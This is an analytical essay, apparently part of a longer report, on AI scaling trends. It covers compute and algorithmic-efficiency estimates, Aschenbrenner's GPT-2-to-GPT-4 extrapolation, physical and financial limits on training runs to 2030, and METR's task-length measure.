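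The exponent varies between studies. Another team, using different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens, found an α of 0.154, and with that value halving takes only a 90-fold increase. It matters more that the curve keeps its shape as models grow. GPT-3 landed on the line that OpenAI had drawn through much smaller models, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out, even though many researchers in 2020 expected the returns to shrink.

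A rise from 5.5% to 9.1% isn't enough to predict what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. If a model learns arithmetic and raises the probability of those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, the average loss falls by only ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002. The model has gone from usually wrong to fairly reliable at sums, but the change is too small to see on the loss curve. Small gains on each token also compound over a long task, as in the earlier example of a 20-step chain.

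Scores on a particular test rise with compute along an S-shaped curve, but researchers can locate that curve only after models have taken the test. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would lift a score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

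These curves can also shift over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted them to the best scores that models reached at each level of pre-training compute, using several thousand models from 2022 to 2026. On four of six tests, a curve fitted to earlier models held for later ones with less than 2% error. In mathematics the curve kept rising, so the best later models scored higher than the best earlier ones with the same pre-training compute.

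### Better algorithms and data

Compute can't explain all of the gains, because the largest model is often not the best one. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4, but *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer, reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

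Researchers measure better methods by the compute they save. A method that reaches the same result with a third of the compute counts as a 3x gain. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI and elsewhere. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation relating each model's performance to its size, training data and date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates their result as a halving every 8.4 months of the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x.

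Small improvements can produce a rate like this without yearly breakthroughs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Six improvements of 1.2x would multiply to about 3x if they combined perfectly.

Ho no longer trusts the figure much. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he uses updated data to give a much wider interval, from 1.5x to 64x a year. He also accepts an objection from another researcher, Parker Whitfill, that the equation treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date, when some have better methods than others. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation can't properly separate the effect of better methods from that of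 larger models. Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Models do differ enough in efficiency for this to matter. Even after allowing for developer, date and compute, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

Other estimates are higher. Ho now guesses about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he says his guess might change from day to day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute from 2023 to 2025.

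The word "catch-up" in that title explains much of the gap. Reaching a level that some model has already reached is easier than reaching it first, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation very quickly reduces the compute needed to match existing abilities, but it doesn't give the best models new ones.

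Mertens and colleagues found both rates in the same data. Among the major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a low score, fell 50-fold in about two years. The progress that all developers shared between early 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. That is about 3.5x a year, close to the older estimate.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

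GPT-2 is a convenient benchmark because it has stayed the same while the cost of matching it has fallen. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has tracked that cost. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he puts the original training cost at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for a week at $8 an hour each. By the end of January 2026, he could train a model to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests for about $73, using one machine with eight H100 chips for 3.04 hours. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

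That figure combines three factors, which can be roughly separated using rental prices and chip speeds. A TPU v3 performed up to 420 trillion operations a second and rented for $8 an hour. An H100 performs about 990 trillion and rents for $3, so a dollar now buys 6.3 times as much arithmetic.

Training also took less computation. Eight H100s at full speed would perform 8.7 × 10¹⁹ operations in 3.04 hours. Good training software keeps them at roughly half of full speed, so the new run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training GPT-2 took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much.

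The remaining factor comes from using more of the chips' capacity. OpenAI's processors could have performed 8 × 10²¹ operations in that week, so if GPT-2 took 9 × 10²⁰, they ran at about 11% of capacity. Raising that to 50% gives a further factor of 4.5.

| Source of the saving | Over seven years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper arithmetic | 6x | 1.3x |
| Software that keeps chips busier | 4.5x | 1.24x |
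| Fewer operations, through better algorithms and data | 20x | 1.5x |
| Together | about 600x | 2.5x |

This breakdown depends on how long GPT-2 was trained, which is uncertain. If OpenAI used three times as many operations as the guess above, the saving in operations rises from about 20x to 60x and the software gain falls to 1.5x. The hardware figure is also debatable, since Nvidia advertises twice the speed for networks in which half the numbers are zero. Using that speed would double the hardware gain and halve the software gain, but leave the saving in operations at about 20x.

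Most of that 20x gain is recent. When Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 in 2024, for $672, he used about a third of the original's operations, mainly by training on better text once instead of on OpenAI's text ten times. The remaining six- or sevenfold gain came over the next year and a half, much of it from hobbyists competing to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible.

### From GPT-2's scale to the frontier

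On this evidence, algorithms and data improve by about 1.5x a year, half the usual estimate of 3x. But the new GPT-2 training runs are about ten million times smaller than Grok 4's, and a method that saves two-thirds of the compute on a small model may save a larger share or none at all on a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect of the biggest change of the past decade, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Most language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Transformers, which include every GPT model, compare the tokens in their input directly with one another. When the team trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer's loss fell more steeply with scale, so its advantage grew. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a weak loss target and 29 times less to reach a stronger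 one.

Extending both curves to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a gain of 352x from the transformer. A better balance between model size and amount of text multiplies that by 3.7, because developers had been building models too large for the text they trained them on. All the other changes the team counted multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain since 2012 is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions would have given a total gain of perhaps 20x. Ho finds the idea plausible but is wary of extrapolating so far, because the largest LSTMs in the experiment used about 100,000 times less compute than the models the team drew conclusions about.

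GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the fall in the cost of matching it doesn't include the largest gain, the switch to transformers. Most later changes to the transformer cut costs by about the same factor at every model size tested. If that also holds for frontier models, the part of GPT-2's savings that came from model design should carry over to them.

Much of the gain may have come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven published training recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from GPT-2's recipe to the 2025 one gave a 3.7x gain, and switching from GPT-2's kind of text to the best of 2025 gave 12x. The two gains overlap, so changing both gave about 15x, or 1.57x a year, rather than the 44x from multiplying them. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar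 overlap in a set of changes that gave 7.9x together, although their separate gains multiply to 21.7x.

Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models. A small model can hold little, so poor text crowds out good text, but a large one has room for both. Strict filtering would also leave so little text that a frontier developer would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than a larger, more mixed collection. Model design could matter more at the frontier than their experiment shows, since much of that research goes into keeping huge training runs from breaking down, which doesn't help small runs that wouldn't have broken down anyway. GPT-2's 1.5x could therefore be too high or too low for the frontier, and finding out would take similar experiments at a much larger scale.

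### Reinforcement learning and longer working

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text, and most text shows finished answers without the false starts that led to them. Reasoning models receive further training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o1 on examples of written reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's own reasoning.

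OpenAI hasn't published the details, but a common version of the method compares each of a model's attempts at a problem with the average of its attempts at that problem. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The training program then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.

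Nobody has to mark the individual steps. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its arithmetic, checking becomes more common. A problem that the model always or never solves has no effect on training, because all eight attempts score the same as the average. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, so tripling post-training compute raised the total by only 2%. Epoch AI estimates that this helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute.

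To measure the gain, Ho and Arden Berg plotted test scores against pre-training compute for OpenAI's ordinary models and estimated how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It would have needed about nine times as much on GPQA Diamond and on the order of ten times as much on two mathematics tests. Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's compute, so anyone who counted only training FLOP would have missed almost all of the improvement.

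Some of the gains come from extra computation each time a model answers a question. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg compared both modes with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that training and extended reasoning contributed about equally, so a total gain of 10x would be roughly 3x from training multiplied by 3x from extended reasoning. Extended reasoning made the answers 10 to 20 times longer. The comparison probably overstates training's contribution, because the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one even with extended reasoning switched off. It also assumes that Anthropic built 3.7 by adding reasoning training to 3.5, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

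The gains are uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially none, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. Mathematics gained a lot, which makes sense because a program can check the answers. Benchmarks tend to use questions with checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the effect on ordinary work.

Cheap post-training also explains why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on old-style post-training, or get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training methods. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and had little time to work out how to apply the new methods to its largest model, so it applied them to a smaller one. Post-training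 compute was then growing by perhaps 10x every four months. Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year, because by then post-training would cost as much as pre-training.

### Adding it up as effective compute

Effective compute combines hardware and algorithmic progress by multiplying the amount of training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer trains with 5 times as much compute as last year, using methods that are 3 times as efficient, effective compute has grown 15-fold. Getting the same performance with last year's methods would have taken 15 times last year's compute.

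From GPT-2 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 500,000-fold in 6.4 years. At 3x a year, algorithms and data add a factor of 3^6.4, or about 1,100, and effective compute grew about 570 million-fold. Because the factors multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by orders of magnitude. Compute contributed 5.7 of them and algorithms about 3, so compute gets 65%. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis likewise credits about two-thirds of the decade's improvement in language models to scale. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, however:

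| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Gain over 6.4 years | Growth in effective compute | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (GPT-2's falling cost) | 13x | 7 million | 83% |
| 3x (the usual estimate) | 1,100x | 570 million | 65% |
| 10x (Ho's guess, with post-training) | 2.5 million | 1.3 trillion | 47% |

Mertens and colleagues attribute a larger share to compute, 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. Their figure rests on a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which looks too high. Meta trained its model on 2 trillion tokens, or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, so GPT-4.5 would have needed 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is only 6.4 × 10²⁵, which implies 76-fold growth. Growth would be 600-fold if GPT-4.5 used as much compute as Grok 4. If the true growth was somewhere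 between these two figures, compute's share would be about 68 to 76%, using the paper's 7.5x for shared algorithmic progress.

A more basic problem is that multiplying assumes a better algorithm gives the same factor of improvement at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls that assumption wrong, since the largest gains so far have favoured large models. Its appendix considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them.

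If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, compute and algorithms have no separate shares to measure. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can also depend on the baseline. Across a series of ever-larger modern transformers with the same design, algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer design scales better and larger models gain more from it, but show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer. Some of what looks like steady invention may therefore be old inventions having a greater effect at larger scale, and that apparent progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

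Scale can't account for all of the gains, though. Ho points out that models kept improving in the year before his February 2026 article, even though training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Reasoning training would also have improved models without much more training compute.

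## Repeating the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4

The best-known argument for AGI this decade extrapolates from the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027 and argued that it would probably produce models better than people with doctorates. By AGI he meant a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to the AI Futures Project's SAR.

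The argument needs five premises:

1. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, language models went from a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-school student's.
2. The gain came from 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, plus what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling": removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a model write out its working or use tools.
3. Developers will add about as many orders of magnitude again by the end of 2027.
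4. The same number of orders of magnitude will bring the same gain in ability.
5. One more gain of that size is enough for AGI.

His estimates, in orders of magnitude, were:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

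The best guess of 5 depends on the larger of the two compute figures. The figure he thought very likely gives a total of only 4.

### The school analogy

Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with children "difficult and flawed" but uses it anyway. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects that models and students are good at different things. GPT-4 could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which a typical student can't, but a student can learn to drive and probably won't invent court cases for a legal brief. If GPT-4 had matched a high-school student, it would already have been doing many more of the jobs that students do. The comparison has the same problem with GPT-2, which could write a page of coherent prose but barely count to five.

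One reply is that the argument only needs the size of the jump, which can be measured with METR's task lengths instead of comparisons to children. The length of programming task that models could complete grew 120-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, reaching 4 minutes. Another 120-fold increase would bring it to 8 hours, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026, at about 12 hours. By METR's central estimate, then, the second jump took less than three years. But Opus 4.6 couldn't take over an AI researcher's job, so either one more jump isn't enough for AGI, or programming tasks leave out much of what the jump has to include. A "jump of the same size" means little without a chosen scale, and there is no way to score a model in school years.

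Kannegieter also argued that language models can't reason and only match patterns in their training text. In July 2024 the best model scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which people averaged 84%. AI has since weakened this objection by proving theorems that nobody had proved before, which it couldn't have copied from its training text. His point about reliability is stronger. A research agent that sometimes invents a result and then builds on it soon becomes useless, but Aschenbrenner mentions hallucination, the usual word for such inventions, once in 165 pages.

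### Adding up unlike gains

Gains from compute and algorithms can both be measured in effective compute, but gains from unhobbling are harder to convert to that scale. Situational Awareness cites a finding that, after training on human feedback, people liked a small model's answers as much as those of a model over 100 times larger. On mathematics, having a model write out its working helped as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. Agent software raised GPT-4's score on a test of real programming problems from about 2% to between 14% and 23%.

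Each of these gains applies only to the test it was measured on. A 100-fold gain and a 10-fold gain don't combine to make a model perform as if it were 1,000 times larger, because giving answers that people prefer doesn't make a model better at algebra. Aschenbrenner accepts that the gains are hard to combine and leaves unhobbling out of his total. But his conclusion depends on unhobbling, because that is what turns a chatbot into something that can do a job.

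His boldest estimate was of how much models could gain from thinking longer. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, a few hundred tokens are a few minutes of thought and a million tokens are about four working weeks. A researcher named Jones had found in 2021 that in the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If language models followed the same rule, thinking 10,000 times longer would match about 3 orders of magnitude more training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

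OpenAI released its first reasoning models three months later, and they worked much as Aschenbrenner had guessed when he suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice and correct its errors. However, Ho and Berg estimated o1's gain at about one order of magnitude on science and mathematics tests, which is less than the Hex rule would allow. Tokens are also a poor measure of work, since GPT-5 Pro solved only 13% of the problems in FrontierMath's fourth tier with up to a million tokens for each.

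Going by the rough guess for Claude Mythos, training compute has grown by 1.7 orders of magnitude since GPT-4. If algorithms improved 3x a year, they added about 1.5 more by the spring of 2026, for a total of 3.2. The same method gives 6.2 for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so by this rough count a second jump of the same size was only half complete when AI began solving open problems in mathematics. Either unhobbling contributed much of the gain in ability, or counting orders of magnitude is a poor guide to ability. So far, AI has looked further from AGI by this count than by its results in mathematics.

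### From scale to ability

The case for the fourth premise is that scaling trends have held over a very wide range. Situational Awareness points out that GPT-4's results on programming problems followed a smooth curve over a million-fold range of compute. But this kind of evidence only covers abilities that have already begun to improve.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, performance on a task usually keeps improving predictably once larger models start to do better at it. If scaling has not yet helped with a task, there is no trend to extrapolate. The study's example of such a task was proving a substantial new theorem without help, which AI later did in 2026. Epoch AI therefore uses scaling to predict the least that AI will be able to do, and says that it can't predict when general intelligence will arrive. The benchmarks may leave out the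 hardest tasks, and nobody knows whether AGI needs more scale, new algorithms or both.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, comes closest to a public test of scale alone. It was a larger pre-trained model without the reasoning training that o1 had received. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern, but OpenAI used less pre-training compute for it than for GPT-4.5.

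GPT-4.5 isn't a very good test, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute it used. Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly three times as much as GPT-4, but that estimate comes from the model's test scores, so using it to judge whether the extra compute helped would be circular.

The expected gain also depends on that figure. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro, tripling compute would raise a score of 50% to about 59%. If OpenAI had used 25 times GPT-4's compute, as xAI did for Grok 4, the score would rise to about 75%. Either result might disappoint a buyer hoping for another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, even though scaling had worked as expected.

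A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, attributes the disappointment to a lack of reinforcement learning. Later models fit that explanation. Grok 4 had plenty of compute, but Transformer reports that some people suspect it lacked other developers' better algorithms. Claude Mythos probably combined a very large training run with the newer methods, and it scored well above the trend. The fourth premise therefore seems to hold only if unhobbling keeps pace with scale.

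### How large a training run is possible by 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether developers could keep increasing training compute 4x a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. Such a run would use about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, which is roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch estimated four physical limits separately and left open whether anyone would pay for the run.

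| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electrical power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (delays in passing data between chips) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power looked like the tightest limit. Epoch AI based its estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training used 16,000 H100 chips and 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become 4 times as efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to save a further factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI's central guess was that the best-supplied company could secure about 8 gigawatts for a single run by 2030, spread over several sites.

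Power supply has grown quickly since then. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI can't use all of this for training. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the company's compute in 2025 went to serving users. Epoch AI also says a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. A six-month training run that ends at the ten-year mark would start in August 2028, so builders should already have started on most of the sites it would use.

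Chip supply now looks less limiting than it did in 2024. Epoch AI calculated that the training run would need chips with the combined speed of almost 20 million H100s. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to equal about 100 million H100s. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor.

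By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, some 13 million of them that year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5x a year. If that continues, total sales will pass 100 million H100 equivalents during 2027 and reach about 340 million by the end of 2028. Growth has slowed from about 6x in 2023, though, and Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

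Data is the least certain limit. The usual rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the amount of text. Epoch AI put the text on the indexed web at about 500 trillion tokens, about 30 times the largest known training set. Training a model with 30 times the parameters on 30 times the text would take 900 times the compute, or about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 5x a year from Grok 4, developers would pass that in the second half of 2028. Images, video and model-generated text could supply more data, though Epoch AI estimates that using generated text would roughly double the compute needed.

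Reasoning training has since made the shortage of text less serious. When a model practises on problems with checkable answers, it produces much of its own training material, so Epoch AI expects that compute can grow even if human-written data grows much more slowly. Such training works best in mathematics and programming. Kannegieter's objection still applies to skills that experts have never written down and that a program can't check.

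Latency is a more distant problem. A model trains on text in batches, and each batch has to pass through every layer before the next can start. Adding chips speeds up the work within a batch but can't remove the delay between steps. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for this limit, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is far above what the current trend would reach by 2029.

### Training compute at the ten-year mark

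The calculation starts from Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, 3.6 years before the ten-year mark. At 5x a year, compute grows about 330-fold (5^3.6) over that period. The table repeats the calculation for 4x (the rate in the 2024 study) and 2.5x (the current growth rate of new chip capacity). Its effective-compute column adds 2.8 orders of magnitude for algorithms that improve 3x a year from GPT-4's release onwards.

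| Yearly growth | Largest run at the ten-year mark (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth in effective compute since GPT-4 (orders of magnitude) | Date of a 2 × 10²⁹ run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 1.6 × 10²⁹ | 8,000 | 6.7 | Spring 2029 |
| 4x | 7 × 10²⁸ | 3,700 | 6.4 | Late 2029 |
| 2.5x | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 700 | 5.7 | Early 2032 |

The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about 6.2 orders of magnitude on the same scale, so the two faster rates would complete a second jump of that size before the ten-year mark, and the slowest would fall a little short. The longer period helps offset slower growth, since the second jump has almost six years and the first took four. If algorithms improve by only 1.5x a year, the estimate for the first jump falls to 5.0 orders of magnitude, and only the 5x rate would roughly match it by the ten-year mark.

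Starting from Claude Mythos instead lowers the highest figure. If Anthropic trained it with 10²⁷ FLOP and finished around April 2026, growth of 5x a year would give about 10²⁹ FLOP at the ten-year mark. That starting point is a guess, but it implies that training compute doubled in the nine months after Grok 4, a rate of about 2.5x a year. Recent growth may therefore be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

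Known data centres give another check on these figures. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for nine months, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations. To reach the 2.5x scenario, a company would therefore have to use the whole existing site for one run. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. The same calculation gives 3.5 × 10²⁸ operations, or twice that with lower-precision arithmetic.

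Reaching 1.6 × 10²⁹ would therefore take between two and five sites of Hyperion's size working together. Developers have already trained models across several clusters, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 as examples. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch AI doesn't expect anyone to build a site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

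### What could slow the trend before 2029

Part of the 5x growth comes from longer training runs, which can't keep getting longer. Developers who wait can start with better chips and methods, so a run that takes too long would be overtaken by one that started later. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach it around May 2027, though it could be anytime from 2025 to 2029. If training time stops growing then and nothing replaces it, growth falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year, and the largest run at the ten-year mark would be about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 1.6 × 10²⁹.

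Another temporary source of growth is the AI developers' rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of all working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20%, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 40% by mid-2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. If the world's compute grows only 2.5x a year, they would need all of the world's AI chips by about the middle of 2029. Since that can't happen, either their growth has to slow before then or it has to make the whole industry's compute grow faster.

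Training runs could grow faster than developers' total compute for a while. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 17 million H100 equivalents for nine months, which is only 5% of the 340 million expected at the end of 2028 if the current trend continues. A developer could also devote more of its own chips to a single run, but would then have fewer for experiments and customers.

Money is probably the harder limit. According to Epoch AI, yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of that spending, growing their compute 4x a year would require total spending to rise about 2.7x a year, even as chips improve. It would go from $1 trillion to $2.7 trillion, and then to more than $7 trillion. Few investors could support that unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster.

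The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These commitments make a sudden stop less likely, but the total includes leases of up to 30 years, so it can't be compared directly with yearly spending. The same companies are running out of cash to invest. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that their combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Demand from AI developers is still rising fast, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI.

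Developers could also slow down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If every developer did the same once, the 5x trend would shift six weeks later, making the largest run at the ten-year mark about 17% smaller. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because research continues in the meantime. A year-long pause by all the leading developers would reduce compute at a given date by up to a factor of five, but chips would keep accumulating unless manufacturing also stopped, so the first runs after the pause could make up some of the loss.

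### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

Aschenbrenner uses these limits to support a further claim, which he summarises as "this decade or bust". He used to think it odd to put so much of the probability of AGI in one decade. He changed his mind when he spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of over years. He estimates that developers will add more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law at its best.

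Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is certain to arrive within the next 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and is equally likely at any point among them. Effective compute now grows about 15x a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so the chance of AGI would be 10% each year. If growth fell to 2x a year after 2030, the yearly chance would fall to 2.5%. The most likely years for AGI would then all be in this decade, but the chance of it arriving within ten years of GPT-2 would be only about 22%, and by the end of 2030 about 40%.

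The example supports a weaker claim than the slogan. Aschenbrenner says only that the single most likely year should fall around the end of this decade, and that reasonable people can disagree about the median. The result also depends on the assumed range. Someone who thinks AGI is probably 3 orders of magnitude away should expect it before the slowdown, but should expect a long wait if they think it is at least 10 away.

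Situational Awareness gives three reasons to expect slower growth after the early 2030s. Companies can't keep multiplying their spending once a training cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion. Chip designers will have made most of the one-off gains from specialising chips for AI. Algorithms should improve more slowly too, because most of the talented researchers who could join the field will already be in it. Aschenbrenner considers this last reason the least certain.

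The spending limit may not be fixed either. He assumes that budgets will eventually grow only as fast as the economy, at about 2% a year, but revenue from AI that falls well short of AGI could pay for more computing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, which doubts that such growth can last. Epoch AI puts the world's total pay for labour at about $60 trillion a year. If AI could do even a tenth of that work, spending trillions on data centres could make sense before AGI exists.

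If spending levels off first, progress won't stop. Epoch AI rejects the idea that it would stop abruptly in 2029, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and each generation is better than the last. But once the budget is flat and the largest runs already use as much of it as developers can spare, the compute used in those runs would grow only as fast as chips improve. At 1.49x a year, a tenfold increase takes 5.8 years, compared with 1.4 years at 5x. Algorithmic progress might slow too, since researchers need compute to test ideas and some past improvements were worth more at larger scale. AI that speeds up AI research could offset part of the slowdown.

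## Extrapolating the length of tasks that models complete

The amount of compute is a poor guide to what models can do, so many forecasters extrapolate ability directly. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project as calling the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". A four-hour task, unlike a score of 40% on FrontierMath, is meaningful to people who have never heard of the test. The scale has no maximum, so in principle it could cover both GPT-2 and an AI that does a year's work.

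### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Most of the others take between a minute and about 30 hours. For example, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Seven tasks are research problems in machine learning, each meant to take an expert eight hours.

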